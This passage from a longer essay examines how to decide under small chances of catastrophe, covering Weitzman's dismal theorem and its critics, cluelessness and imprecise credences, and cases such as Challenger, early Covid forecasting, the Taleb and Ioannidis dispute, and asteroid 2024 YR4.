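As g approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, so a small error in g greatly changes high estimates of sensitivity. Weitzman considered an extra feedback from greenhouse gases stored in permafrost and other soils, which one study had estimated would add 0.067 to g. That raises a sensitivity of 3°C to only 3.6°C, but it raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. He rounded these figures to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called them "wildly uncertain".

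Expected loss depends on the tail of the damage distribution rather than that of the temperature distribution. In Weitzman's rounded figures, doubling the warming from 10°C to 20°C divides its probability by five, which corresponds to a Pareto exponent of about 2.3. If damage grows with the square of the warming, the exponent for damage is half that, about 1.16, and the worst 1% of outcomes accounts for about 53% of the mean damage. If damage grows with the cube, the exponent is below 1 and the mean is infinite. Two rough probabilities cannot establish that the tail has this form, but the calculation shows how much the expected loss depends on a damage function that nobody has observed at such temperatures.

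Later evidence has made very high sensitivities look less likely. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, in 2021, kept the best estimate of 3°C but narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C. It rated a sensitivity between 2 and 5°C very likely, meaning at least 90% probable, with medium confidence in the upper figure. If about half of the remaining probability lies above 5°C, the sensitivity with a 5% chance of being exceeded has fallen from Weitzman's 7°C to about 5°C. Adding his extra feedback to 5°C gives 6.9°C, compared with the 11.5°C he calculated. The new range constrains the chance of 8 or 10°C less tightly, because many different tails are compatible with a 5% chance of exceeding 5°C.

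### Nordhaus, Pindyck and the limit on losses

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, the economist William Nordhaus (2009) agreed with Weitzman that the choice of distribution matters, but found that the theorem needs special conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. Nordhaus (2010) later explained that fat tails lead to an infinite expected loss when exposure is also unlimited.

Robert Pindyck disputed the second condition in a 2011 symposium with both men. He argued that it makes little sense for the value of an extra unit of consumption to grow without limit. If that value has a limit, its expected value is finite even with a fat tail. Suppose consumption cannot fall below 1% of today's level and η is 2. An extra unit is then worth at most 10,000 times its value today, so a one-in-a-million chance of the worst case adds at most 1% of today's value to the expected value.

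Pindyck also pointed out that a thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. A 10% chance of losing half of all consumption adds 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 to the expected value of an extra unit of consumption. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 98% adds 0.0001 × 2,500 = 0.25, so on these figures the more likely but milder disaster deserves more attention.

Weitzman had anticipated a limit of this kind and thought it hid the difficulty. If the lowest possible consumption is 0.1% instead of 1%, the maximum value of an extra unit rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and no evidence shows which level is right. He admitted that he did not know how governments should apply the theorem. Taken literally, it might have implied that people should forgo the industrial revolution. It might also apply to pandemics, asteroids or strangelets, though he felt climate change was the most serious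 case. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its technical form.

Pindyck's objection makes the expected value of an extra unit of consumption finite, but that value still depends on the tail. With a floor at 1% of consumption, a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the floor adds 10 to the expected value, 25 times as much as a 10% chance of losing half of consumption. The parties therefore still have to estimate how likely the worst cases are and how bad they could be.

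### When the expected value does not exist

A distribution can also have tails so fat in both directions that it has no average. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, thinks this may be true of humanity's future. *The unexpected value of the future* (Wilkinson 2022) begins with the Pasadena game, whose prizes alternate between gains and losses. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Adding these terms in different orders can produce any total, so the game has no expected value.

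He then describes a future in which people spread into groups too far apart for one disaster to destroy them all. Each group sometimes founds a new one and sometimes dies out. If founding is at least as likely as dying out, the probability of a very large total population falls extremely slowly. In the simplified version he analyses, a total ten times larger is still about a third as likely to be exceeded. The average life might be good or bad, so the good futures add up to plus infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity, and their sum is undefined.

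Any probability of this future above zero leaves the whole calculation undefined, even for a choice between saving a child and doing nothing. Wilkinson agrees that endless growth may be physically impossible, but he doubts that anyone can be certain of it. He proposes an extension of expected value theory that can compare such prospects, and he notes that some forms of risk aversion would also avoid the problem.

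Wilkinson's argument is also a problem for Chappell's. One credible model with high stakes can make the expected stakes high, but if any of the models is like Wilkinson's, the expected stakes are undefined. A firm upper limit on the size of the future would make them defined again, but the answer would then depend on where the limit was set, as it does with Weitzman's minimum consumption.

### What could reveal a tail's shape

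Direct evidence about a tail comes from a long record of similar events of different sizes. Wars and earthquakes have such records, but even these are short for this purpose. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, the standard error of an estimated exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. An estimate of 1.3 from thirty wars would therefore have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.8. At the top of that interval, the worst 1% of wars accounts for about 14% of expected deaths, while at the bottom, the expected number of deaths per war is infinite. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side of the estimate would take about 650 wars.

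No war can kill more people than are alive, but that limit helps less than one might hope. Suppose every war in the record killed at least 1,000 people and none could kill more than 8 billion. The expected number of deaths per war is then about 2,300 at the top of the exponent's range and about 78,000 at the bottom. The fit also assumes that the largest wars follow the same pattern as the smaller ones, and a change in weapons could make that false.

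For rarer events, even a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Ruling out a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 years without the event. Averages of past losses are misleading too. If losses follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.1, the worst one-in-a-million outcomes account for 28% of the mean, but a sample of 100 losses has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one.

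Researchers can sometimes learn about a tail without waiting for extreme events. For climate sensitivity, they can study ancient climates, recent warming and the physics of clouds. A value that fits one line of evidence may conflict with another. Engineers can test components to destruction, and physicists can look for stars that would no longer exist if a particle were dangerous. Each method requires a known mechanism or a natural experiment that has already happened. We have neither for the settlement of other stars or the long-term survival of a technological civilisation, so estimates of their tails still depend mainly on the prior.

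## Do opposite possibilities cancel, and can action change the odds?

Someone who knew exactly how likely extreme outcomes were might still not know whether to act. The good extremes could offset the bad ones, or there might be nothing anyone could do about either. TFD's objection to Chappell was about outcomes that offset each other.

### One large term does not settle the sum

In the Reflective Altruism thread, TFD argued that the math of expected value shows only that a small chance of a large outcome can dominate the total. Whether it does depends on the other terms. TFD's example was the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Large positive values have small probabilities, but they don't raise the mean above 0 because equally large negative values are just as likely. Values above 3 add about 0.0044 to the mean, and values below −3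 subtract the same amount.

A much smaller gain can offset a large possible loss if it is likely enough. A 1% chance of losing 1,000,000 adds 10,000 to the expected loss. A gain of about 10,101 in the other 99% of cases would bring the total to zero, though that gain is only about a hundredth of the possible loss.

Chappell told TFD that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes guarantees high stakes only when considered by itself, not once other possibilities are weighed against it. He agreed that ideally we would model every possibility, but added that "as finite creatures, we need heuristics".

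His point about reassurance still holds despite this objection. A 99% chance that nothing happens contributes zero to the sum, so it can't cancel anything. But an estimator of the net stakes also has to look for large terms of the opposite sign, and for moderate ones probable enough to add up. She can still ignore any group of outcomes whose combined contribution is small, so TFD goes too far in suggesting that she has to model every possibility.

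Large possible gains and losses can matter even when they cancel in expectation. Suppose someone is considering an action with a 1% chance of gaining 1,000,000 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000,000. Its expected value is zero. If a test could reveal the result in advance, she would act only when the result was good, which would raise the expected value to 1% of 1,000,000, or 10,000. She therefore has a strong reason to investigate, even though she has no reason yet to act.

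### Harms with nothing on the other side

An accident's death toll cannot fall below zero, so no possible outcome can offset the deaths expected from a disaster. Kent calculated that RHIC's main safety bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths. The 99.999998% chance of no disaster does not reduce that figure, because an outcome with no deaths adds zero to the expected toll.

Possible benefits can offset risks when people compare whole courses of action. A collider's discoveries might save lives, and those lives belong in the comparison, but someone has to give a reason to expect that the discoveries would save them.

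Long-run effects are less one-sided. If a charity saves a child's life, that child may have descendants for thousands of years, some of whom might prevent wars while others start them. Extinction would kill everyone alive, which is purely harmful, but it would also remove a future that might have been good or bad.

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, considers what follows if we have no idea whether the distant future will be good on balance. It cites the poor record of long-range forecasting. Philip Tetlock studied experts' political and economic forecasts for 20 years and found that their accuracy fell towards chance for predictions five years ahead. Estimates of the value of humanity's future depend on lives being good on average over a period of 100 million to 10 billion years.

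If this ignorance makes good and bad futures of every size equally probable, the expected value of the long-term future falls from 10²⁸ or more to zero. The value of reducing extinction risk is then roughly the number of deaths in the event itself, multiplied by the reduction in risk. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk by 1 in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives in expectation. If that reduction costs $1 billion, as Greaves and MacAskill suggested, each life saved costs $12,500, about four times as much as through the health programmes in Tarsney's comparison. The preprint also concludes that certain global health charities would be more cost-effective than reducing existential risk.

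However, a small change in the probabilities moves the expected value far from zero. Suppose the future will be worth either +10²⁸ or −10²⁸. If the good future has a probability of 50.5% instead of 50%, the expected value is 10²⁶. We can't conclude from a poor forecasting record that 50% is right and 50.5% is wrong.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

"Longtermist Myopia", a chapter by the philosophers Amanda Askell and Sven Neth in the collection that Chappell was discussing, makes the related argument that even people who care about the future as much as the present have reasons to focus on near-term consequences when making decisions. One reason is epistemic diffusion, the claim that the effects of an action become harder to predict over time, until we are clueless about them. In a chaotic system, small initial uncertainties grow until prediction fails.

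*Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, a blog post, distinguishes effects that become unpredictable from causal diffusion, in which effects fade. Ripples from a stone fade, whereas a slight disturbance in the atmosphere may change next year's storms in ways nobody can predict. The far-future terms in the sum are close to zero if effects fade, but may be enormous and of unknown sign if effects only become unpredictable.

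Chappell treats cluelessness, like other models that imply low stakes, as one account of our situation. On others, we are uncertain but not clueless. To him, a loss of population now seems more likely to make the long-term population smaller than larger, and a global nuclear war seems more likely to harm humanity's future than to help it. These expectations could be wrong, but that would surprise him, and he sees very little credibility in the opposite view.

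Suppose someone gives 90% credence to a model on which an action's long-run effects average to zero, and 10% to one on which they are worth 100. The expected value of those effects is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, all of it from the second model. Chappell says that cluelessness "drops out" of the comparison. He compares cluelessness to moral nihilism, the view that nothing matters morally. Someone who gives nihilism half her credence still gets all her moral reasons from the other half.

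### When a credence is a range

Anthony DiGiovanni replied in the comments that this might answer a version of epistemic diffusion that uses precise probabilities, but he thinks the strongest case for cluelessness uses imprecise credences. An imprecise credence is a range of probabilities, such as 40% to 70%, that a person assigns when the evidence gives her no reason to pick one number within it.

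In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) describes how imprecise credences entered this debate. Greaves had considered a simple response to unpredictable effects, which is to choose the option with the highest total expected value. She allowed that this may ultimately be correct. Andreas Mogensen called it naive because he thinks our uncertainty about all the effects of a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation can't be reduced to a precise value or probability distribution. Both explored imprecise credences as an alternative.

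*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) represents such beliefs with a set of probability distributions. It pairs them with a decision rule called maximality, under which one action is preferred to another if and only if it has higher expected value on every distribution in the set. The range of probabilities is not a margin of error around a credence that more thought would reveal. It also differs from ordinary model uncertainty, where averaging the models produces a single number.

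For example, suppose a programme will save 1,000 lives if it works and cause 1,000 deaths if it backfires. Doing nothing has a value of zero. The last column includes a small improvement that saves 50 more lives whatever happens.

| Credence that the programme works | Expected lives saved | Expected lives saved with the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −200 | −150 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 |
| 70% | 400 | 450 |

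Someone with a precise credence of 50% is indifferent between the original programme and doing nothing, so saving 50 more lives makes the programme the better choice. Someone whose credence ranges from 40% to 70% has expected values from −200 to 400. The improvement raises these to between −150 and 450. Because this range still includes zero, maximality does not require her to choose the programme over doing nothing. She does prefer the improved programme to the original, because it is better by 50 on every distribution. The improvement would have to save more than 200 lives to make the programme better than doing nothing throughout her range.

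Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. DiGiovanni illustrates it with a proposed pause in AI development, which might reduce existential risk or backfire. Nearly 34,000 people had signed an open letter supporting a pause. If the number rose to 40,000, the evidence in favour would be slightly stronger, but someone who had no idea whether a pause would help could reasonably still have no idea.

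### Does cluelessness still drop out?

If the expected value under the 90% clueless model ranges from −200 to 400 instead of averaging zero, and the action is still worth 100 under the 10% model, the overall expected value runs from 0.9 × (−200) + 10 = −170 to 0.9 × 400 + 10 = 370. The confident model adds only 10 to each end of the range, so it remains unclear whether the action is good or bad in expectation.

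Chappell could answer that the stakes in his confident models are much higher than 100. In this example, a value above 1,800 would lift the whole range above zero. But the clueless model is about the same distant future, so its stakes should grow as well. Suppose both models allow for outcomes as large as 1,000,000, and a gain of that size is guaranteed if the confident model is right. If the clueless model's credence in a good outcome is still 40% to 70%, the confident model needs more than about 17% credence to make the action better than doing nothing. At Chappell's 1%, the action is better only if the bottom of the clueless model's range is above about 49.5%.

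Imprecise credences are therefore a more serious problem for his argument than an average of zero. But DiGiovanni admits that the endpoints of a range are somewhat arbitrary, though he thinks a range is less arbitrary than a single number. Maximality can also seem too cautious. If the credence that the programme works ran from 49% to 99%, its expected value would run from −20 to 980, and the rule would still not favour it over doing nothing.

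When beliefs are this indeterminate, maximality permits a very wide variety of actions. DiGiovanni suggests choosing among them for other reasons, such as moral constraints that don't depend on total consequences. More research may not help, because it can settle some considerations and still leave a range that includes zero.

### A large risk that nobody can reduce

A decision depends on how much an action would change the expected stakes, as well as on how high they are. The benefit of a precaution is the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it, which can be zero however large the danger is. In the next table, each measure costs $1 million.

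| Chance of disaster | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Effect of the measure | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 billion | 800 million | none | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1,000 | halves the chance | 500 |

The 10% danger has 800,000 times as many expected deaths, but spending on it achieves nothing. The same money saves lives at $2,000 each when spent on the smaller danger.

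Nobody can reduce a risk only if nobody can reduce either its probability or the harm it would cause. Insurance doesn't change the homeowner's chance of a fire, but it is worth buying because it reduces the financial loss she would suffer. Similarly, a town that cannot prevent an earthquake can still strengthen its buildings to limit the damage.

The best model fallacy can recur here. Suppose the measure against the 10% danger will almost certainly fail but has a one in a million chance of removing the danger completely. It saves 800 lives in expectation, more than the measure against the smaller danger. If the chance of success is one in a billion, it saves fewer than one. But such a measure might also backfire. If it had an equal one in a million chance of raising the risk from 10% to 20%, the expected benefit would be zero again.

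### Extinction delayed by one second

Reducing the risk of extinction over the next few years may also do less good than it appears to. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, argues that this may mainly shift probability to futures only slightly better than early extinction. He later gave Chappell an extreme example in which a population of 10 billion faces a 10% risk of extinction over the next ten years and practically none afterwards. An intervention removes the entire 10% risk, but only by delaying extinction for one second. One second of life for 10 billion people adds up to about 317 years. Since extinction was only 10% likely, the expected gain is about 32 years of life.

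Chappell replied that some ways of averting extinction might buy only a second but others would buy far more time, and that these longer extensions make the expected value high. Suppose averting extinction has a 99% chance of buying one second and a 1% chance of buying a million years. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.01 × 10 billion × 1 million, or 10 trillion years of life, and the one-second cases add only about 31 years.

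Grilo's case is also hard to reconcile with its own assumptions. If there is practically no risk after ten years, humanity should last a very long time once it survives the decade. A one-second delay would be typical only if the danger came just after the decade ended.

Grilo answered that a vast future can be plausible even if its probability is very hard to change. He had argued this earlier from how he expects an intervention's effects to decay. He said an intervention can have astronomical value only if some worlds would be astronomically valuable with it and practically neutral without it. Grilo finds such worlds extremely implausible, while Chappell finds them reasonably credible.

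The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt had pressed Grilo on the same point in 2024. He noted that birth takes up about 0.0001% of a life, but a medical intervention during birth can add decades. He also imagined a new risk with a 1% chance of ending the universe at once. It would lower the expected value of the future by 1%, so removing it would restore that 1%. Grilo accepted the arithmetic but thought removing such a risk would be practically impossible. Even if Grilo is right, removing it would still be worth as much as Cotton-Barratt says.

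How long an intervention protects people probably depends on the danger. Deflecting an asteroid removes that asteroid permanently. Talking a leader out of a nuclear attack leaves the weapons in place, and if the chance of war is then 10% each year, preventing the attack delays war by about ten years on average.

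## How institutions have handled small chances of disaster

Public officials often have to choose before anyone can say how likely a disaster is or how much their measures would help. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price offers them the rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks even well-qualified commentators forget this in public debate, partly because it has no slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", so he tries to supply one with his title.

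The rule follows from multiplying probability by stakes. If investigating a danger costs as much as one life is worth and is enough to avert it, then a danger that could kill 100 people is worth investigating when its probability is above 1 in 100. For a danger that could kill 8 billion, the threshold is 1 in 8 billion.

Price adds that unequal burdens of proof are justified when one kind of error is worse than the other, and quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on two institutions that already work this way. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, so that they miss as few real ones as possible. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. When the possible harm is a catastrophe, Price puts the heavier burden on whoever wants to set the concern aside.

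### The launch of Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, had warned his managers about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours against flying. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. One NASA official said he was appalled, and another, Lawrence Mulloy, asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

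NASA's management told the commission investigating the Challenger accident that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch. The physicist Richard Feynman surveyed NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100. If NASA launched a shuttle every day, it would lose one about every 274 years on average at management's figure, and one about every hundred days at the engineers' figure.

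The case fits Price's rule less well than he suggests. Boisjoly and his colleagues thought a known fault made this launch, in this weather, too dangerous; they were not just warning of a remote possibility. The managers' mistake was to dismiss good evidence that the probability of disaster was high, when waiting for a warmer day would have been far less harmful than losing a shuttle and its crew. Challenger better illustrates Price's advice about whom to believe. He writes that safety experts often bring unwelcome news, and that people with other interests at stake have a motive to discredit them.

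Price wrote the paper because of a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called stories about existential risk fearmongering. He objects that the journal had not assembled the expertise to dismiss a concern raised by leading AI scientists such as Stuart Russell, though he doesn't say how likely such a disaster is. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on an acceptable risk to the species. A one-in-10-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive would still mean 800 expected deaths. The aviation figure is a rate per flight, and Price does not say whether the bound should apply to each new AI system, to each year or to the whole enterprise.

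Price anticipates the objection from Pascal's mugging, which he imagines as a variation on Mulloy's question: "When do you want us to launch – never?" He replies that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. Requiring expertise rules out the mugger, but it does less to settle a dispute that, as Price acknowledges, has major figures on both sides. The second reply will not persuade critics who think the claimed probabilities have no sound basis.

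### A pandemic that probably would not happen

In early 2020 much of the press told readers not to worry about the new coronavirus. In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Slate Star Codex, 2020), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalls Vox tweeting that the virus would not cause a deadly pandemic and the Daily Beast calling flu the real threat. Journalists later said they had only relayed the opinions of health officials and epidemiologists.

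Alexander criticizes people for treating "probably not a disaster" as a reason to do nothing. He doesn't blame anyone for failing to predict the pandemic. On 20 February, Tetlock's superforecasters, who have an outstanding record, gave a 3% chance of 200,000 or more cases a month later, which is what happened. The stock market had reached a record high eight days before. Alexander asks what probability the experts journalists consulted had in mind. If it was 10%, the news was a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people and keep everyone else at home for months.

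He had seen the same difference in a survey about cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Frequent users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid to have their brains frozen, put the chance of success at 12%. A control group with no interest in cryonics put it at 15%, so the two groups drew opposite conclusions about what to do from similar estimates.

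On 6 February 2020, when China had reported 24,324 Covid cases, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but still possible. She then published another article advising people to stock up on essentials. Her first article was wrong as a prediction, but Alexander considers her advice exactly right. He also defends the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who in 2014 quoted an official projection of a million Ebola cases by the end of the year. The actual number was about 30,000, but she had said only that a million might happen, and warnings like hers might have helped contain the outbreak.

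That defence is reasonable for one warning, but someone who raised the alarm about everything could use it too. Readers can distinguish a careful forecaster from an alarmist only by checking a record of many warnings. If someone gives a 10% chance of disaster on fifty occasions, about five disasters should follow if the estimates are accurate.

The 3% forecast concerned the number of cases within a month, so it was compatible with a much higher chance that the virus would spread widely later. UnHerd quoted an interviewee, Liptay, who said that in government he would prepare for the 95% outcome instead of the 50% one. That is better than planning for the median, but it is a cut-off like those that philosophers have proposed for small probabilities. A government that followed his advice literally would not prepare for a disaster with a 3% chance, because it lies beyond the 95% outcome.

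Alexander thinks quarantines and social distancing would have been worthwhile for a 10 or 20% chance of averting catastrophe. He doesn't estimate what they would have cost.

### Taleb and Ioannidis on preparing for the worst

Those costs became part of a public dispute that June between Nassim N. Taleb, a writer on risk and former trader, and John P. Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), the institute's journal invited both men to set out their views and criticize each other's.

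Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that it makes no sense to predict a single death toll for a pandemic. Taleb and Cirillo had studied 72 past pandemics and found a tail exponent below 1, which makes the average death toll infinite. Uncertainty about the growth rate makes prediction even harder. If an outbreak grows for 30 days at a continuous rate of 10%, 20% or 30% a day, each equally likely, it will end up about 20, 403 or 8,103 times its original size. The average is 2,842, about seven times the middle case.

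Taleb and colleagues also reject what the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls the delay fallacy, the inference that because we will know more later, we should not decide now. They argue that passengers who doubt the pilot's skill should leave while the plane is still on the ground. Where survival is at stake, they demand evidence of no harm instead of evidence of harm, which is a stricter version of Price's burden of proof. They apply this standard only to systemic dangers that multiply. They object to Ioannidis's comparison of the daily risk of dying of COVID-19 for people under 65 with the risk of driving between 13 and 101 miles, because car crashes are not contagious.

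In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) reply with a list of forecasts that alarmed governments for little reason. The table includes several of these forecasts and one of Ioannidis's own.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UK deaths from swine flu, 2009 | 3,100–65,000 | 457 |
| Hospital beds needed in New York, spring 2020 | up to 140,000 | 18,569 patients in hospital on 10 April |
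| Intensive care beds needed in New York | up to 40,000 | 4,908 in use on 10 April |
| Deaths in Georgia in the month after reopening | over 23,000 | 896 |
| US deaths from COVID-19 in the first season (Ioannidis) | fewer than 40,000 | 116,400 by 23 June |

Ioannidis blames the last error mainly on "behaving like an expert (i.e. a fool)". The June paper's doubts about at least one forecast were also premature. Ashish Jha of Harvard had predicted that US deaths would pass 200,000 in September. The paper listed this prediction and noted that daily deaths had already fallen below the rate he assumed, but the total did pass 200,000 that month.

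Some of the gap between forecasts and outcomes may arise because people who expect a disaster change their behaviour. Taleb and colleagues argue that nobody can judge a forecast by its accuracy when this happens. Ioannidis and colleagues accept that a wrong prediction may do some good, but they warn against crediting harsh restrictions with the whole gap. Neither side could observe what would have happened without the restrictions.

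Their more important objection is that anyone who plans for the worst case of a disease should also consider the worst case of the precautions against it. Hospitals that expected a surge of COVID-19 patients postponed cancer treatment and sent infected people to nursing homes, where the virus killed many residents. Patients with heart attacks stayed away from hospitals. One projection was of 1.4 million extra deaths from tuberculosis by 2025 under a prolonged lockdown. Taleb had compared precaution to fire insurance, and they answer that a long lockdown may be like paying more for the policy than the house is worth.

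They also question the list of 72 pandemics, which they regard as only the best known of thousands of outbreaks that may each have killed more than 1,000 people. Taleb and colleagues respond that random selections of 30 from the list give similar exponents. This shows that the result doesn't depend on any single entry, but it can't show what the list leaves out. Adding thousands of smaller outbreaks would lower the average death toll per outbreak, but the list would still include all the plagues that killed millions.

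The two sides were closer on policy than their tone suggests. Ioannidis had supported the first lockdowns, when 50 million deaths seemed possible, and Taleb and colleagues describe lockdowns as the result of neglecting cheaper measures such as quarantine for travellers. Both recommend masks. They disagree about how to respond to new evidence. Taleb and colleagues say that learning about a disease does not change its tail, whereas Ioannidis and colleagues want governments to drop extreme forecasts once the evidence makes them implausible.

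Ioannidis and colleagues have the stronger argument here. We can use the record of past plagues to judge what to expect from a disease we know nothing else about. But if doctors then establish that a virus kills fewer than 1% of the people it infects, it cannot kill more than 80 million of the world's 8 billion people unless it mutates or hospitals collapse. Both are real possibilities, and Taleb and colleagues mention them, but their probabilities have to be estimated separately. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who discussed the exchange in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), agreed with Taleb that point forecasts are close to useless and added that "distributional forecasts are really hard".

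### An asteroid with a 3% chance of impact

Astronomers can wait and look again, which epidemiologists could not do in February 2020. In late 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres across that had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. An impact could have devastated a city. When the estimated chance passed 1%, it triggered the international planetary defence response. Universe Today's *As Expected, the Threat from 2024 YR4 has Essentially Dropped to Zero* explains that the response at that stage was a greater effort to study the object.

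Sky at Night Magazine followed the estimate through February 2025.

| Date | Estimated chance of hitting the Earth |
|---|---|
| 7 February | 2.3% |
| 17 February | 2.6% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.005% |

The figure for 18 February was the highest impact probability NASA had ever recorded for an object this size or larger, according to NASA's *Dark Skies Bring New Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4, Lower Impact Probability*. Six days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) to the United Nations space office put the chance at 0.004%.

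ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) points out that when an asteroid is going to miss, astronomers expect the estimated chance of impact to rise and then collapse. The asteroid's possible positions on the possible impact date can be treated as a line, with every point equally likely. At 3.1%, the line is about 32 times as long as the Earth is wide. If new observations rule out half of the line, the chance doubles to 6.2% if the Earth lies in the remaining half and drops to zero if it doesn't. These results are about equally likely, so the average is still 3.1%. The climb from 2.3% to 3.1% was therefore no reason to expect the estimate to keep climbing, and the chance that it would reach 100% was 3.1%.

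More observation was the right response even though the asteroid was probably harmless. Suppose that an impact would do $20 billion of damage, that a $1 billion mission would certainly prevent it, and that $10 million of telescope time would show whether the asteroid would hit. With a 3.1% chance of impact, doing nothing has an expected cost of $620 million. Launching the mission immediately costs $1 billion. Observing first and launching only if necessary has an expected cost of $10 million plus 3.1% of $1 billion, or $41 million. If the damage were $100 billion, launching immediately would be better than doing nothing, but observing first would still have an expected cost of only $41 million.

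The calculation depends on having time to act on what the telescopes find. In February 2025, nearly eight years were left before the possible impact. But from that spring, the asteroid was too faint for every instrument except the James Webb Space Telescope. If the chance of impact had still been 3% when the asteroid faded from view, space agencies might have had to start designing a mission without knowing whether they would need it.

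The Moon remained a possible target for asteroid 2024 YR4, and its chance of being hit rose from 1.7% in February 2025 to 4.3%, higher than the Earth's had ever been. NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact after the Webb telescope observed the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026. NASA attributed the change to more precise knowledge of the asteroid's path, not a shift in the path itself. According to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), the asteroid will pass the Moon at a distance of 22,900 km, give or take 800 km, and the same analysis rules out any collision with the Earth for a century.

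Smithsonian magazine reported that the episode gave space agencies a chance to test their procedures. The 3.1% estimate was not a mistake. If astronomers announce many impact probabilities of 3%, and the figures are sound, about 32 in every 33 of those asteroids should miss.

### How people choose between tiny risks

The asteroid network set its 1% trigger in advance. People without such a rule may struggle to adjust their response to the size of a small probability. In *Human decision making in black swan situations* (2018), the psychologists Amy Perfors and Nicholas Van Dam report two experiments on rare, total losses. They had found few laboratory studies with probabilities below 1 in 200, so they tested probabilities as low as 1 in 10,000.

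The first experiment had 519 American participants. Each started with between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth 10 cents per thousand, and chose between a safer option with a smaller gain and a riskier one with a larger gain but a small chance of losing every point. For one group, the safer option had no risk of losing everything and gave an even chance of winning 5 points. For the other, the safer option also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything, and the riskier option had fifteen times that chance. In both groups, the riskier option was better on average for people with fewer than 5,000 points and worse for people with more.

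Participants leaned slightly towards a risk-free option when there was one, but strongly preferred the riskier option when both could wipe them out. The number of points they stood to lose made no detectable difference. Perfors and Van Dam infer that people notice whether a catastrophic risk is present but take little account of its size, so when both options carry such a risk, they treat the risks as equal and choose the larger gain.

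Participants also chose a strategy for 2,000 plays. Over that many plays, a 1 in 10,000 risk has about an 18% chance of occurring at least once, and a risk fifteen times as large has a 95% chance. People became somewhat more cautious, but those given two risky options still slightly favoured the riskier one. In the second experiment, with 485 new participants, the chances of total loss were ten times higher, and the safer option was much better for everyone. With two risky options, a small majority still took the riskier one when choosing for a single play, and participants showed no clear preference when choosing for 2,000 plays.

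No one could lose more than 70 cents, and the words "lose everything" may have drawn attention away from the numbers. People might weigh a risk of death or bankruptcy more carefully. But if their intuitions do not separate 1 in 10,000 from 15 in 10,000, those intuitions are unlikely to help in the dispute over humanity's future, where credences may differ far more, with one side at 1% and the other at 10⁻²⁰.

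People who picture a terrible outcome may react to the outcome itself and ignore how unlikely it is, a related tendency that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. They may then demand protection from a danger that hardly exists, or refuse a vaccine because its risk is not exactly zero. Perfors and Van Dam speculate that doctors might do better to stress that going without the vaccine is risky too. When officials try to calm the public by calling a danger "extremely unlikely", some listeners will hear only that it is possible and others will hear that it won't happen.

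### The case against a low bar

Sunstein's point can be used against Price. If vivid disasters already get more attention than their probabilities justify, a slogan that lowers the bar for big ones may worsen that bias. It also rewards exaggeration, since anyone who wants attention can describe a larger catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues concede that some risk claims are frivolous, as some lawsuits are. Ioannidis and colleagues suspect that extreme forecasts are more likely to be published, and worry that as epidemics become easier to detect, governments will have more and more occasions to declare an emergency.

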